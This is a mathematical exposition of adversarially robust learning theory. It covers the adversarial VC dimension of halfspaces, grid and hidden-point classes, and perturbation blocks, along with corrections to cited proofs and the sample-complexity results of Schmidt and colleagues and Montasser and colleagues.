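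The theorem also assumes that the learner finds an exact minimizer of the empirical robust loss. Cullina and colleagues acknowledge that this cannot be done efficiently with the 0-1 loss. In practice, adversarial training uses a smooth loss instead, such as the logistic loss. It searches for harmful perturbations by projected gradient descent, which takes repeated small steps that increase the loss while staying inside U(x).

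The proof still applies to the trained model, because G covers every hypothesis in H, however the learner found it. With high probability, the model's robust risk exceeds its empirical robust risk by at most the bound on G. But a gradient search may miss perturbations that cause errors, so the error rate it finds on the sample may be lower than the empirical robust risk. A method that proves an upper bound on the loss over U(x) avoids this problem.

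Hanneke and Shaeiri cite experiments on *robust overfitting*, in which further adversarial training lowers the robust training loss but worsens performance on new data under attack. These results are consistent with the theorem, because the bound on G is small only when m is much larger than AVC. For a smaller sample, the bound may exceed 1, which makes it uninformative. If AVC is infinite, no sample is large enough to make the bound small.

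### Finite AVC and uniform convergence

For the robust loss, uniform convergence means that the empirical robust risks of all hypotheses in H approach their robust risks simultaneously, at a rate that does not depend on D. *On Learnability, Complexity and Stability* (2013) calls a family of functions with such a uniform law of large numbers a uniform Glivenko–Cantelli class. The robust loss class is one exactly when AVC is finite.

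The derivation above bounds how far the robust risk can exceed the empirical robust risk. The same argument with the two risks swapped bounds the reverse difference.

For the converse, suppose that AVC is infinite and fix any sample size m. The robust loss class then shatters some set of 2m labelled pairs. Let D be uniform on these pairs. A sample of size m contains at most m of them, so at least half are missing. By shattering, some h in H has robust loss 0 on every pair in the sample and 1 on every missing pair. The empirical robust risk of h is 0, and its robust risk is at least 1/2. Such an h exists for every sample of size m, and m was arbitrary, so uniform convergence fails.

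The same construction shows that RERM can fail. The distribution is realizable because shattering also gives a hypothesis with robust loss 0 on all 2m pairs. The bad h has no robust errors on the sample, so both hypotheses minimize the empirical robust loss, and RERM may return the bad one. Finite AVC is therefore both necessary and sufficient for RERM to work regardless of how it breaks ties.

### Learning without uniform convergence

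In ordinary binary classification, no algorithm can learn a class with infinite VC dimension. The proof places D on a large shattered set of inputs and picks their labels at random. The class can produce any labelling of the set, so the labels in the sample give no information about the labels of the other inputs.

Learnability against an adversary does not imply finite AVC, because the robust loss class shatters pairs whose labels are already fixed. Different hypotheses may err on different pairs even though the labels are easy to predict.

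The following example shows the difference. Let the inputs be the real numbers, let H contain every predictor, and let U(x) = {0, x}, so the adversary can leave x alone or replace it with 0. Take m different nonzero inputs, all with label -1. A predictor that labels 0 as -1 has robust loss 1 on exactly those pairs whose input it labels +1. H contains such a predictor for every labelling of the m inputs, so the robust loss class shatters the m pairs. This holds for every m, so AVC is infinite.

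Yet the problem is easy. If h gives -1 at 0, the adversary can make it err on every example with label +1. The constant predictor -1 errs only on those examples, so it is at least as good as h. Similarly, the constant predictor +1 is at least as good as any h that gives +1 at 0. The learner therefore only has to choose between the two constant predictors, which it can do by picking the more common label in the sample. O(log(1/δ)/ε²) examples are enough.

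This learner is a version of RERM, because one of the two constants always attains the lowest empirical robust loss. Another version of RERM fails when D draws x from a continuous distribution between 1 and 2 and every label is -1. It returns the predictor that gives -1 at 0 and at the sample points, and +1 everywhere else. This predictor has an empirical robust risk of 0 but a robust risk of 1.

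Montasser and colleagues place robust learning in Vapnik's *general learning setting*, where such behaviour is possible. A problem in this setting consists of a hypothesis class H, observations z from an unknown distribution, and a loss for each pair of a hypothesis and an observation. The learner tries to minimize the expected loss. For robust learning, z is the labelled pair (x, y) and the loss is the robust loss. The loss in this setting need not compare a single prediction with a label, as it does in ordinary classification, and the random-label argument relies on that comparison.

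*Multiclass learnability and the ERM principle* (2013) notes that uniform convergence always implies learnability in this setting, and that researchers believed the converse was also true except in trivial cases. *Learning From An Optimization Viewpoint* (2012) describes one such case, where a class contains a hypothesis that is better than all the others on every observation. ERM always picks that hypothesis, even if the rest of the class does not converge uniformly. The two constant predictors in the example above play nearly the same role.

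Vapnik excluded these cases by requiring *strict consistency*. Under this condition, for any chosen level, the lowest empirical risk must still approach the lowest true risk after every hypothesis with true risk below that level is removed. This prevents a single excellent hypothesis from hiding the behaviour of the others. He proved that strict consistency is equivalent to one-sided uniform convergence, in which G goes to zero.

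But learning can also succeed without uniform convergence in less trivial problems. *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010) gives examples in the general learning setting, including some from stochastic convex optimization, where the learner looks for a point that minimizes the average of randomly drawn convex functions. *Learnability and Stability in the General Learning Setting*, by the same researchers, shows that some problems may require a rule other than ERM and that stability characterizes learnability. Roughly, a learning rule is stable if changing one training example has little effect on the loss of its output.

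Montasser and colleagues construct a class with VC dimension d = 1 and infinite AVC that an improper learner can robustly learn but no proper learner can. For improper learners, *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* and Hanneke and Shaeiri's 2026 paper derive sample-size bounds from d alone.

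## Halfspaces under norm-bounded perturbations

Without an adversary, the number of examples needed to learn halfspaces in p dimensions is proportional to p. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues asked whether that many also suffice when an adversary perturbs the test inputs. Cullina and colleagues answered yes the same year by proving that if each U(x) is a ball around x, halfspaces have an adversarial VC dimension of p + 1 at every radius, the same as their ordinary VC dimension.

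### The theorem

A halfspace with weight vector a and offset b labels x as +1 if a·x > b and as -1 if a·x < b. In the 2018 proof, the halfspace counts as wrong on the boundary, where a·x = b, whatever the true label. The class includes a = 0, which gives the two constant predictors.

The theorem concerns an adversary with the same set B of possible shifts at every input, so that U(x) = x + B. The set B must be nonempty, closed, convex and symmetric, which means that it contains -z whenever it contains z. Let V be the largest linear subspace inside B. Theorem 2 of the 2018 paper then gives

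AVC(H, U) = p + 1 - dim(V).

A ball of finite radius contains no complete line, so V contains only the origin and AVC = p + 1, whatever the radius r. This holds for every ℓq norm with q ≥ 1, which measures a shift z by (|z_1|^q + ... + |z_p|^q)^(1/q). (The usual name is ℓp, but p is the input dimension here.)

Enlarging one side of a halfspace by a ball gives another halfspace, so each family of enlarged regions has VC dimension p + 1. The general bounds from enlarged regions therefore only place AVC between p + 1 and 2(p + 1). Theorem 2 removes the factor of two from the upper bound, which gives AVC = p + 1.

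### When a halfspace makes a robust error

A shift z changes a·x by a·z. The most the adversary can add is

ρ(a) = max over z in B of a·z,

and by symmetry the most it can subtract is also ρ(a). If B is the ball of radius r in some norm, ρ(a) is r times the *dual norm* of a. For three common norms it is:

| Norm | What the adversary may do | ρ(a) | ρ(a) for a = (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | change each coordinate by at most r | r (\|a_1\| + ... + \|a_p\|) | 7r |
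| ℓ2 | move the input a Euclidean distance of at most r | r √(a_1² + ... + a_p²) | 5r |
| ℓ1 | make changes whose sizes add up to at most r | r max \|a_i\| | 4r |

A positive example is safe if a·x - b stays above 0 after the adversary subtracts ρ(a), and a negative one if it stays below 0 after the adversary adds ρ(a). A halfspace is therefore robustly right on (x, y) exactly when

y(a·x - b) > ρ(a).

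Dividing by ρ(a) turns the left-hand side into a *signed distance* from x to the boundary, measured in units of the farthest the adversary can move an input towards the boundary. It is positive if x is on the correct side, and the halfspace is robustly right when it exceeds 1.

This is a margin condition. *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (2020) notes that learning halfspaces robustly is essentially equivalent to the classical problem of learning them with a margin.

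### The upper bound

Let k = p + 1 - dim(V) and take any n > k labelled pairs (x_i, y_i). To show that the robust loss class does not shatter them, we only need to find one error pattern that no halfspace produces.

Suppose first that a·v is nonzero for some v in V. The adversary can move any input arbitrarily far along v in either direction, so it can always move it across the boundary. Such a halfspace is wrong on every pair, so it produces only the pattern with n errors.

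All other halfspaces have a weight vector perpendicular to V. For these, ρ(a) is finite, because a closed, convex, symmetric set extends to infinity only in the directions of V. Multiplying a and b by the same positive number does not change the halfspace, so one can normalise the weights to make ρ(a) = 1. The signed distances are then

u_i = y_i(a·x_i - b),

and the halfspace is right on pair i exactly when u_i > 1. Each u_i is linear in a and b. Weight vectors perpendicular to V form a space of dimension p - dim(V), and the offset adds one more dimension. The vectors u = (u_1, ..., u_n) therefore all lie in a linear subspace of dimension at most k.

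Since n > k, there is a nonzero vector w perpendicular to this subspace. If the entries of w add up to a negative number, we replace w with -w. The sum is now at least 0, so w has at least one positive entry.

The missing pattern is to be right on the pairs with w_i > 0 and wrong on all the others. Suppose a halfspace produced it. Then u_i - 1 would be positive wherever w_i is positive, and at most 0 elsewhere. Every product w_i(u_i - 1) would be at least 0 and at least one would be positive, so their sum would be positive. But w is perpendicular to u, which makes the sum equal to

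w·u - (w_1 + ... + w_n) = -(w_1 + ... + w_n) ≤ 0.

This is a contradiction. The halfspaces that are wrong on every pair do not produce the pattern either, because the pattern requires a halfspace to be right on at least one pair. Therefore AVC ≤ k.

The normalisation has a small gap. If B is flat, such as a segment in the plane, a may be perpendicular to all of B, so that ρ(a) = 0 and no rescaling makes it 1. Leaving out the normalisation and comparing u_i with ρ(a) instead of 1 closes the gap. The final sum becomes -ρ(a)(w_1 + ... + w_n), which is still at most 0.

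The choice of label for boundary points does not affect the result. Labeling them +1 makes some of the strict inequalities in the proof weak. But w is also perpendicular to the vector u given by a = 0 and b = -1, so the products w_i y_i sum to 0. Some pair w_i and y_i must therefore have opposite signs, and the inequality for that pair stays strict.

A square in the plane shows the argument at work. Let B be the disc of radius 1. Give (0, 0) the label -1 and give (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2) the label +1. In that order, the four values of u are

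b, 2a_1 - b, 2a_2 - b and 2a_1 + 2a_2 - b.

No halfspace gets only (2, 2) wrong, because the last value is the sum of the other three. If a halfspace is right on the first three pairs, each of their values exceeds ρ(a), so the last exceeds 3ρ(a) and the halfspace is right on (2, 2) too.

The opposite pattern does occur. The halfspace with boundary x_1 + x_2 = 1 and its positive side towards (2, 2) is right only on (2, 2), which is 2.12 from the boundary. The other three corners are only 0.71 away, so the adversary can push each of them across. Without an adversary, both patterns are impossible, because each would require a line separating one pair of opposite corners from the other. The adversary makes one of them possible, but the proof shows that it cannot make both possible, so the dimension stays the same even though the set of patterns changes.

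### The lower bound

The lower bound needs only positive labels. A halfspace is wrong on (x, +1) exactly when a·x - b ≤ ρ(a), or equivalently when

a·x ≤ b + ρ(a).

This is the condition for an ordinary error by the halfspace with weights a and offset b + ρ(a). Conversely, the ordinary errors of a halfspace with weights a and offset b' are the robust errors of the halfspace with the same weights and offset b' - ρ(a). So on positive examples, the robust loss patterns are the same as the ordinary ones.

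If B is bounded, the robust loss class therefore shatters any p + 1 points that ordinary halfspaces shatter. These include any p + 1 affinely independent points, such as three non-collinear points in the plane. If V has positive dimension, the same argument applies to p - dim(V) + 1 affinely independent points in the subspace perpendicular to V, with weight vectors restricted to that subspace.

The points can be arbitrarily close together. For example, the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), all with label +1, can be shattered when B is again the disc of radius 1, even though (0, 0) lies in all three perturbation sets. The line x_1 + x_2 = 0.5 separates (0, 0) from the other two points. With a = (1, 1), ρ(a) = √2 ≈ 1.41, so the shifted boundary is x_1 + x_2 = -0.91. All three points are now on the positive side, but (0, 0) is 0.65 from the boundary, within the adversary's reach, and the other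 two are 1.35 away, so the classifier is wrong on (0, 0) alone. Similar shifts produce the other seven patterns.

Cullina and colleagues proved the lower bound differently, by spreading the points far enough apart for halfspaces to separate them robustly under every labelling. This step contains an error in the preprint. There, they take the origin and a basis of the subspace perpendicular to V, scale them all by 3 divided by the smallest distance between any two of these points, and claim that the robust loss class shatters the resulting points whatever their labels.

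This fails in three dimensions for the Euclidean ball of radius 1. The origin and the three unit vectors have a smallest distance of 1, so the scaled points are the origin, (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3). Label the origin -1 and the others +1. To classify all four points robustly, a halfspace needs a boundary more than 1 from the origin and more than 1 from the triangle formed by the others. No such boundary exists, because the triangle is only √3, or about 1.73, from the origin. The problem does not show up in the distances between pairs of points, because the centre of the triangle is closer to the origin than its corners are.

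The conference version corrects the step. For each way of splitting the points into two groups, it picks an affine function that equals 1 on one group and 0 on the other. It then computes the most that the adversary can change this function, and chooses a scale large enough to keep the change to at most 1/3 for every split. For the three-dimensional example, the scale is 3√3, or about 5.2. Half the distance from the origin to the triangle is then 1.5, which is enough.

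An appendix in the preprint gives another proof of the upper bound, for any classifier whose positive and negative regions are both convex. It answers the reviewer who found the result surprising and asked what "other variants of halfspace classifiers" meant. The proof uses Radon's theorem, that any p + 2 points in p dimensions can be split into two groups whose convex hulls share a point. In ordinary learning, a classifier with convex regions cannot label one group +1 and the other -1, because the shared point would need both labels.

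With an adversary, the proof in the appendix uses an error pattern in which every point of one group has some perturbation labelled +1 and every point of the other has some perturbation labelled -1. These perturbations may separate the two groups' hulls. But where the classifier is robustly correct, its label holds on the whole perturbation set, so those points can be shifted within their perturbation sets to make the hulls meet again.

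The appendix gives all of these compensating shifts the same sign, but the two groups need opposite shifts. B is symmetric, so it also contains the opposite shift, and the calculation works with this correction. Theorem 2 therefore holds despite the slips in the preprint.

A later paper, *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (2020), cites the theorem as an upper bound of p + 1 but defines halfspaces without an offset. For that smaller class, the same proof gives p, because the vectors u depend only on a. Distances also matter more without an offset, because every halfspace is then wrong on any example whose input lies inside B, so a shattered set must stay away from the origin.

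### Free directions and other shapes

If an adversary in the plane can set the second coordinate to any value but cannot change the first, B is a vertical line. This line is its own largest subspace, so dim(V) = 1 and AVC = 2 instead of 3. The adversary can push any input across a boundary that is not vertical, because such a boundary crosses every vertical line. Only vertical boundaries and constant predictors can classify any input correctly under this attack, and they are equivalent to halfspaces on the first coordinate. Halfspaces on a line have VC dimension 2, while thresholds have 1, because a halfspace can have its positive side on either the left or the right. AVC is still 2 if the adversary can also change the first coordinate by up to r.

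Each additional free direction lowers the dimension by one. If B is the whole space, only the constant predictors are ever right, and AVC = 1. A spam filter that uses p word counts therefore has an AVC of p if the sender can set one of them at will. The filter has to ignore that count to be robust, so the lowest robust risk may be high even though the sample bound is slightly smaller.

The theorem's convexity assumption is unnecessary when B is closed and bounded. The loss of a halfspace depends on B only through the largest and smallest values of a·z over z in B, and replacing B with its convex hull does not change these values. AVC is therefore also p + 1 for the star-shaped ℓq balls with q below 1.

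The set B need not be symmetric either. For example, if an adversary can only brighten pixels, B lies to one side of the origin. Shifting the offset b by the average of the largest and smallest values of a·z over z in B gives the same condition for correct classification as before, with ρ(a) replaced by half the difference between those values.

Convexity does matter for some unbounded sets. Suppose the adversary may choose any one coordinate and set it to any value, so that B is the union of the p coordinate axes. The adversary can then cross the boundary of any halfspace with a nonzero weight vector, from any starting point, by changing a coordinate with nonzero weight. Only the constant predictors can be right under this attack, so the AVC is 1. The formula would suggest p, because the largest subspaces inside B are single axes.

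The only assumption the proof needs throughout is that B is the same at every input. If the available shifts depend on x, each pair has its own ρ, and the sign of the final sum is no longer known.

### What the theorem implies for sample sizes

Substituting p + 1 for AVC in the general bounds shows that RERM over halfspaces needs on the order of p/ε² examples in the agnostic setting and at most (p/ε) log(1/ε) in the realizable setting, apart from the terms in δ. These orders are the same with and without an adversary.

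These bounds describe the hardest distribution, and for other distributions the adversary can make learning much harder. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) studies data that some halfspace classifies with zero robust risk. For some families of such distributions, robust learning requires at least on the order of p/ε examples, whichever ℓq norm defines the perturbations, although finding a classifier that is accurate but not necessarily robust takes fewer. This lower bound matches the upper bound from the AVC up to a logarithmic factor. If the data can be separated by a margin somewhat larger than r, another upper bound holds that does not depend on p.

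Learning a robust halfspace can be computationally hard even when it requires few examples. In the realizable setting, the constraints y_i(a·x_i - b) ≥ ρ(a) are convex in a and b, so standard optimization methods can handle them. For the setting with label noise, *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* cites hardness results that make the usual agnostic formulation intractable for some common norms.

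### The Gaussian example of Schmidt and colleagues

The title *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* seems to contradict Theorem 2. Schmidt and colleagues draw a label y at random and then an input x from a Gaussian with mean yθ and standard deviation σ in each coordinate. The unknown vector θ has length √p, and σ is at most a small constant times p^(1/4). The adversary can change each coordinate by up to r.

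One example is enough for ordinary learning. From a single pair (x, y), the learner forms w = yx and predicts the sign of w·x' for a new input x'. With high probability, this classifier's risk is at most 1%. Schmidt and colleagues prove that one example is also enough for robust learning if r is at most p^(-1/4)/4. For larger r, up to 1/4, averaging yx over a constant times r²√p examples is enough.

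The dual norm explains the difference. Let p = 10,000 and σ = 5, and let every coordinate of θ be 1. For a new positive input, w·x' averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so errors are rare. But the adversary can lower w·x' by r times the dual norm of w, which is the sum of the |w_i|. That sum is about 40,700, mostly because of noise in the single training example. With r = 0.25, the adversary can subtract about 10,200, enough to make the classifier err on roughly half of all inputs.

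Averaging 25 examples cuts the noise in each coordinate of w from 5 to 1. The sum falls to about 11,700, so the adversary can subtract only about 2,900, and errors are rare again. The noise in w has little effect on clean inputs because it mostly cancels out over 10,000 coordinates, but the adversary can line up its shift with the noise in every coordinate.

Schmidt and colleagues also prove that no learning algorithm can do much better, even if it doesn't output a halfspace. They draw θ from a standard Gaussian and set σ to a constant times p^(1/4). If m is below a constant times r²√p/log p, every algorithm has an expected robust risk of at least (1 - 1/p)/2, which is at best slightly better than always predicting the same label.

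The proof fixes the training sample and considers the distribution of θ given that sample. A new positive input is then Gaussian around some vector v, and a new negative input has the same distribution around -v. An adversary who subtracts v from positive inputs and adds v to negative ones makes the two classes identically distributed, so any predictor is wrong half the time on average. The adversary can do this if no coordinate of v exceeds r in absolute value. The coordinates of v are typically about √(m/(σ² + m)) in size, and the largest of the p coordinates is about √(2 log p) times larger, which leads to the condition on m.

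This adversary uses one shift per class, and the shift depends on the training sample but not on the predictor. AVC can exceed d only if the adversary gains from adapting to the hypothesis, and this one does not. The learner needs the extra examples because a small sample leaves too much uncertainty about θ, and an increase in AVC would not measure that uncertainty.

The two results are compatible. Theorem 2 leads to a bound of order p that holds for every distribution, while Schmidt and colleagues study one Gaussian family, where an adversary raises the number of examples needed from one to about √p. Both numbers are below p, but the family is far easier than the worst case without an adversary and loses part of that advantage with one. Montasser and colleagues call the example an interesting separation, but set it apart from their own distribution-free analysis. They note that learning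 for particular distributions is harder to characterize in general, since uniform convergence may be unnecessary and ERM may not be optimal even without an adversary.

The gap also depends on the kind of predictor. Schmidt and colleagues consider a second family in which every coordinate is -1 or +1 and agrees with a class pattern slightly more than half the time. One example is again enough for ordinary learning. Against an adversary, any algorithm that outputs a halfspace needs at least on the order of r²p/log p examples, for r up to a small multiple of p^(-1/4). But for any r below 1, one example is enough for a predictor that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of -1 and +1, because the rounding removes the perturbation. Rounding also makes this predictor nonlinear, so results about proper learning of halfspaces do not apply to it.

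Their experiments with neural networks showed a similar pattern. On MNIST, a set of nearly black-and-white images of handwritten digits, adding a rounding layer to the network greatly reduced the number of examples needed for robust accuracy. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 reached a robust accuracy of 47% on test images, about 50 percentage points lower than on the training images.

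The extra examples in the Gaussian family also don't all need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) proves that additional unlabelled inputs are enough to close the gap. Unlabelled inputs reveal the line through the two class means, so labels are needed only to determine which end is positive.

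## Classes where perturbations raise or lower the dimension

Norm-bounded perturbations leave the dimension of halfspaces unchanged. For other classes, an adversary can raise the dimension from 1 to infinity or lower it from infinity to 1, depending on H and U.

### One positive point on a grid

Let the inputs be the points of the integer grid Z^p, and let H consist of one predictor h_u for each grid point u, where h_u outputs +1 at u and -1 everywhere else. The VC dimension of H is 1, because any single point x gets +1 from h_x and -1 from every other predictor, but no predictor outputs +1 at two different points.

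Now suppose the adversary can change each coordinate by at most 1, so U(x) is a box of 3^p grid points centred on x. Every box contains points that h_u labels -1, so h_u is robustly wrong on every positive example. On a negative example (x, -1), it is robustly wrong exactly when u lies in the box around x.

The dimension already rises when p = 1. For the pairs (0, -1) and (1, -1) on the integer line, the box around 0 is {-1, 0, 1} and the box around 1 is {0, 1, 2}. The predictor with u = -1 gets only the first pair wrong, u = 2 gets only the second wrong, u = 0 gets both wrong, and u = 5 gets both right. The AVC is therefore at least 2.

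Cullina and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3 that the AVC of this class is at least p, so it can exceed d by any amount. Their proof uses the 2^p predictors h_u with every coordinate of u equal to 0 or 1, and p negative examples x_1, ..., x_p, where x_i has -1 in coordinate i and +1 in every other coordinate.

To find out whether u lies in the box around x_i, compare the two points coordinate by coordinate. In coordinate i, they differ by 1 if u_i = 0 and by 2 if u_i = 1. In every other coordinate, x_i has a 1 and u has a 0 or a 1, so they differ by at most 1. Coordinate i therefore decides the matter, and the corrupted version of h_u has these outputs:

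- ⊥ at x_i if u_i = 0;
- -1 at x_i if u_i = 1.

Since x_i has label -1, the robust loss is 1 exactly where u_i = 0. As u runs through all 2^p strings of zeros and ones, the loss patterns do too. For p = 2 the examples are (-1, 1) and (1, -1), and the four patterns are:

| u | Distance from (-1, 1) | Distance from (1, -1) | Robust losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1, 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1, 0 |
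| (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0, 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 0, 0 |

Distance here means the largest difference in any coordinate. The displayed formula in the printed proof is correct, but the explanation mistakenly gives u_i = 1 as the condition for both distances and puts ⊥ where u_i = 1 instead of where u_i = 0.

The enlarged regions also give an upper bound. The positive region of h_u is the single point u, and its enlargement is the box around u. The enlarged negative region is the whole grid for every u. So V₊ = 0, and the AVC equals V₋, the VC dimension of the family of boxes.

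Boxes in p dimensions cannot shatter 2p + 1 points. Taking one point with the smallest value and one with the largest value in each coordinate gives at most 2p points, and any box that contains these also contains the rest. The AVC therefore lies between p and 2p. The same bounds hold for every integer radius r ≥ 1, because the lower bound still works if the coordinates of x_i are -r and r instead of -1 and 1.

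Theorem 3 uses a different class for each p, but a single class can have d = 1 and infinite AVC. Let the domain be the disjoint union of the grids Z^1, Z^2, Z^3 and so on. For each point in the domain, let H contain the predictor that is positive only there. Let U(x) be the box of radius 1 around x within its own grid. No predictor gives +1 to two points, so d is still 1. But for every p, the robust loss class shatters p pairs from Z^p, so the AVC is infinite. Each U(x) is finite, but the sizes of these sets are unbounded.

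Cullina and colleagues conclude from the grid example that an adversary can slow convergence to the best hypothesis. RERM does converge more slowly if it breaks ties badly, as it can on any large shattered set.

A different learner can solve the problem on Z^p without any data. Every h_u is wrong on all positive examples, so the learner must only avoid putting u where many negative examples lie within reach. It can list at least 1/(εδ) grid points whose boxes do not overlap and pick one at random. The probabilities of these boxes under D add up to at most 1, so the chosen box has probability at most εδ on average. By Markov's inequality, the chance that it has probability above ε is at most δ. This learner is proper, since it outputs some h_u.

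### A private negative point for each bit string

Montasser and colleagues construct a similar gap in ordinary space in Lemma 2 of their 2019 paper, with U(x) a ball of fixed radius r around x. Their construction works even on a line.

The construction uses m inputs x_1, ..., x_m whose balls U(x_i) do not overlap. The class has one predictor h_v for each m-bit string v, built so that its robust loss at x_i is v_i. Each pair (v, i) with v_i = 1 gets its own point in U(x_i), different from x_i and from the points for all other pairs. The predictor h_v outputs -1 at the points for v and +1 everywhere else.

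With m = 2 there are four predictors:

- h_00 gives +1 everywhere;
- h_10 has one negative point, in the first ball;
- h_01 has one negative point, in the second ball;
- h_11 has one negative point in each ball.

The two negative points in each ball are different. In general, half of all strings have v_i = 1, so each ball holds 2^(m-1) of these private points. For m = 10, that makes 512 points per ball and 5,120 in total. A ball in real space has infinitely many points, so it can hold them for any m.

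The predictor h_v is robustly wrong on (x_i, +1) exactly when it labels some point in U(x_i) negative, which happens exactly when v_i = 1. All 2^m loss patterns occur on the m pairs (x_i, +1), so the robust loss class shatters them. It cannot shatter more than m pairs because H has only 2^m members, so the AVC is exactly m.

The VC dimension is still 1. To check this, take any two points of the domain:

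- If one of them is not a private point, every predictor labels it +1.
- If both belong to the same h_v, that predictor labels both -1 and all the others label both +1.
- If they belong to different predictors, no predictor labels both -1.

At least one of the four patterns is missing each time, so H cannot shatter two points.

All the predictors agree on the clean inputs x_1, ..., x_m. If D is uniform on the pairs (x_i, +1), every h_v has zero ordinary risk, but its robust risk is the fraction of ones in v, which can be any multiple of 1/m from 0 to 1.

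To get an infinite AVC on the real line, repeat the construction for m = 1, 2, 3 and so on in separate stretches of the line. No two predictors share a negative point, so the argument for d = 1 still applies. (Montasser and colleagues modify a union of this kind to obtain their class that no proper learner can robustly learn.)

The increase in this example comes from predictors that can change their label at isolated points. It does not require an unusual adversary, since the perturbation sets are the same balls for which halfspaces keep their dimension of p + 1.

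### How unrelated errors become correlated

Both constructions raise the dimension because each predictor gives one label everywhere except at a few points, where it gives the other label, and no two predictors share any of these exceptional points.

If H shatters m points in the ordinary sense, then each point gets each label from at least 2^(m-1) predictors, one for every labeling of the other m - 1 points. In these classes, each point gets its exceptional label from at most one predictor. Hence 2^(m-1) ≤ 1, so m is at most 1.

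With an adversary, 2^(m-1) predictors must err somewhere in U(x_i), but they can err at different points. The robust loss depends only on whether the ball contains an error, not on its location, so the losses of predictors with no exceptional point in common can be correlated. For m = 2, the predictors h_10 and h_11 have unrelated negative points in the first ball, yet both have robust loss 1 on (x_1, +1). On the grid, h_u with u = (0, 0) and h_u with u = (0, 1) are positive at different points, but both points lie in the box around (-1, 1).

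If no two of the 2^(m-1) predictors share an exceptional point, the adversary needs a different perturbation to make each one err, so the ball must contain at least 2^(m-1) points.

### Lowering the dimension with blocks

Discarding the location of errors can also remove patterns. Suppose H contains every labeling of a finite domain, and the domain is split into b blocks. The adversary may replace x with any point in the same block, so U(x) is that block. Without an adversary, H shatters the whole domain, so d is the number of points in the domain. With this adversary, the AVC is b.

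For the upper bound, suppose a shattered set contained two pairs from the same block, whose inputs therefore have the same perturbation set. If their labels agree, every predictor has the same loss on both, so no predictor can get one right and the other wrong. If their labels differ, no predictor can get both right, because it would have to give the whole block both labels. A shattered set therefore contains at most one pair from each block.

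The lower bound uses one input from each block, labeled +1. For any loss pattern, H contains a predictor that outputs +1 throughout the blocks where the pattern has loss 0 and -1 throughout the others. All 2^b patterns occur, so AVC = b.

Suppose each input is a string of 10 bits and the adversary can reorder the bits. Strings with the same number of ones form a block, so there are 11 blocks. The class of all labelings has VC dimension 1,024, but its AVC is 11 because a predictor can be robustly correct on a string only if it gives every reordering of that string the same label. The AVC of halfspaces falls for a similar reason when the adversary can move inputs any distance along some direction.

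With a single block, the AVC is 1, even if the domain and d are both infinite. Montasser and colleagues use this case to show that a class with infinite VC dimension can be robustly learnable. Only the two constant predictors matter, as in the earlier example with U(x) = {0, x}, and in the realizable setting the learner can choose between them from a single example.

The same perturbation sets can raise the dimension of one class and lower that of another. One example uses the hidden-point construction with m = 3, restricted to the centres and private points. Treating each ball as a block gives three blocks of five points each. The class of all 32,768 labelings of these 15 points has VC dimension 15, which the perturbations lower to an AVC of 3. The hidden-point class contains only eight of these labelings and has VC dimension 1, but its AVC is also 3.

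### Stronger adversaries and smaller dimensions

A stronger adversary never lowers the robust risk of any predictor, but it can lower the AVC. For the grid class, it follows from the definition that the AVC is 1 without an adversary and at least p at radius 1. If U(x) is the whole grid, every h_u takes both labels on U(x), so the adversary can make it err on every example. Only one loss pattern remains, and the AVC is 0.

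On a finite grid, the AVC can rise and then fall as the perturbation radius r grows. Let each coordinate be -1, 0 or 1, and let U(x) contain the grid points within r of x. The proof of Theorem 3 uses only these coordinate values, so it still applies at r = 1. At r = 2, the adversary can move any point to any other. With p = 10 coordinates, the domain has 59,049 points, and the AVC is 1 at r = 0, at least 10 at r = 1, and 0 at r = 2.

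For any class, the AVC is at most 1 when U(x) is the whole domain, because this is the case of a single block. It is exactly 1 if H contains a constant predictor and at least one other predictor, and 0 otherwise. The hidden-point class contains h_00...0, which is constant, so its AVC falls back to 1 and not to 0. The classes compare as follows:

| Class | AVC if U(x) = {x} | AVC for an intermediate adversary | AVC if U(x) is everything |
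|---|---|---|---|
| One positive point on Z^p | 1 | p to 2p (boxes of radius r ≥ 1) | 0 |
| Hidden points in m balls | 1 | m (balls of radius r) | 1 |
| All labelings of n points, n ≥ 1 | n | b (b blocks) | 1 |
| Halfspaces in p dimensions | p + 1 | p + 1 (balls of any radius) | 1 |

In the grid class, each predictor is initially wrong on only one negative input. As the boxes grow, it makes more errors, which overlap with those of other predictors in many different ways, and the number of loss patterns increases. Once the boxes cover the whole domain, all predictors are wrong everywhere, so their losses are identical.

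### Requiring correctness on most perturbations

In the constructions that raise the dimension, each predictor errs on only a tiny part of each ball. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) proposes a weaker requirement that ignores such rare errors. It puts a probability distribution on the perturbations, such as the uniform one, and counts a predictor as wrong on (x, y) only if it mislabels the perturbed x with probability greater than ρ.

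This removes the increase in both examples above. On the grid with p = 2 and radius 1, h_u mislabels at most one of the nine perturbations of a negative example. With ρ = 1/9, every predictor therefore counts as correct on all negative examples and wrong on all positive ones, so the loss class has dimension 0. In the construction of Montasser and colleagues, a uniformly random perturbation lands on a private point with probability zero, so the dimension collapses even at ρ = 0.

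Robey and colleagues prove that the dimension of the loss class collapses for a modified hidden-point class in which small regions of positive volume replace the private points. The regions are small enough that no h_v gives -1 on more than a fraction ρ₀ of any perturbation set. For ρ₀ = 0.01, the dimension is at least 8 at ρ = 0. When 0.01 ≤ ρ < 0.99, all predictors have the same loss on each example, so the dimension is 0, although the paper gives it as 1.

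The weaker requirement protects much less against an attacker who searches for errors. A network trained with Robey and colleagues' method correctly classified at least 99% of random perturbations for 88.55% of CIFAR-10 test images, but its accuracy under a gradient-based attack was 0.71%. Standard adversarial training reached 82.32% and 47.07% on the same measures.

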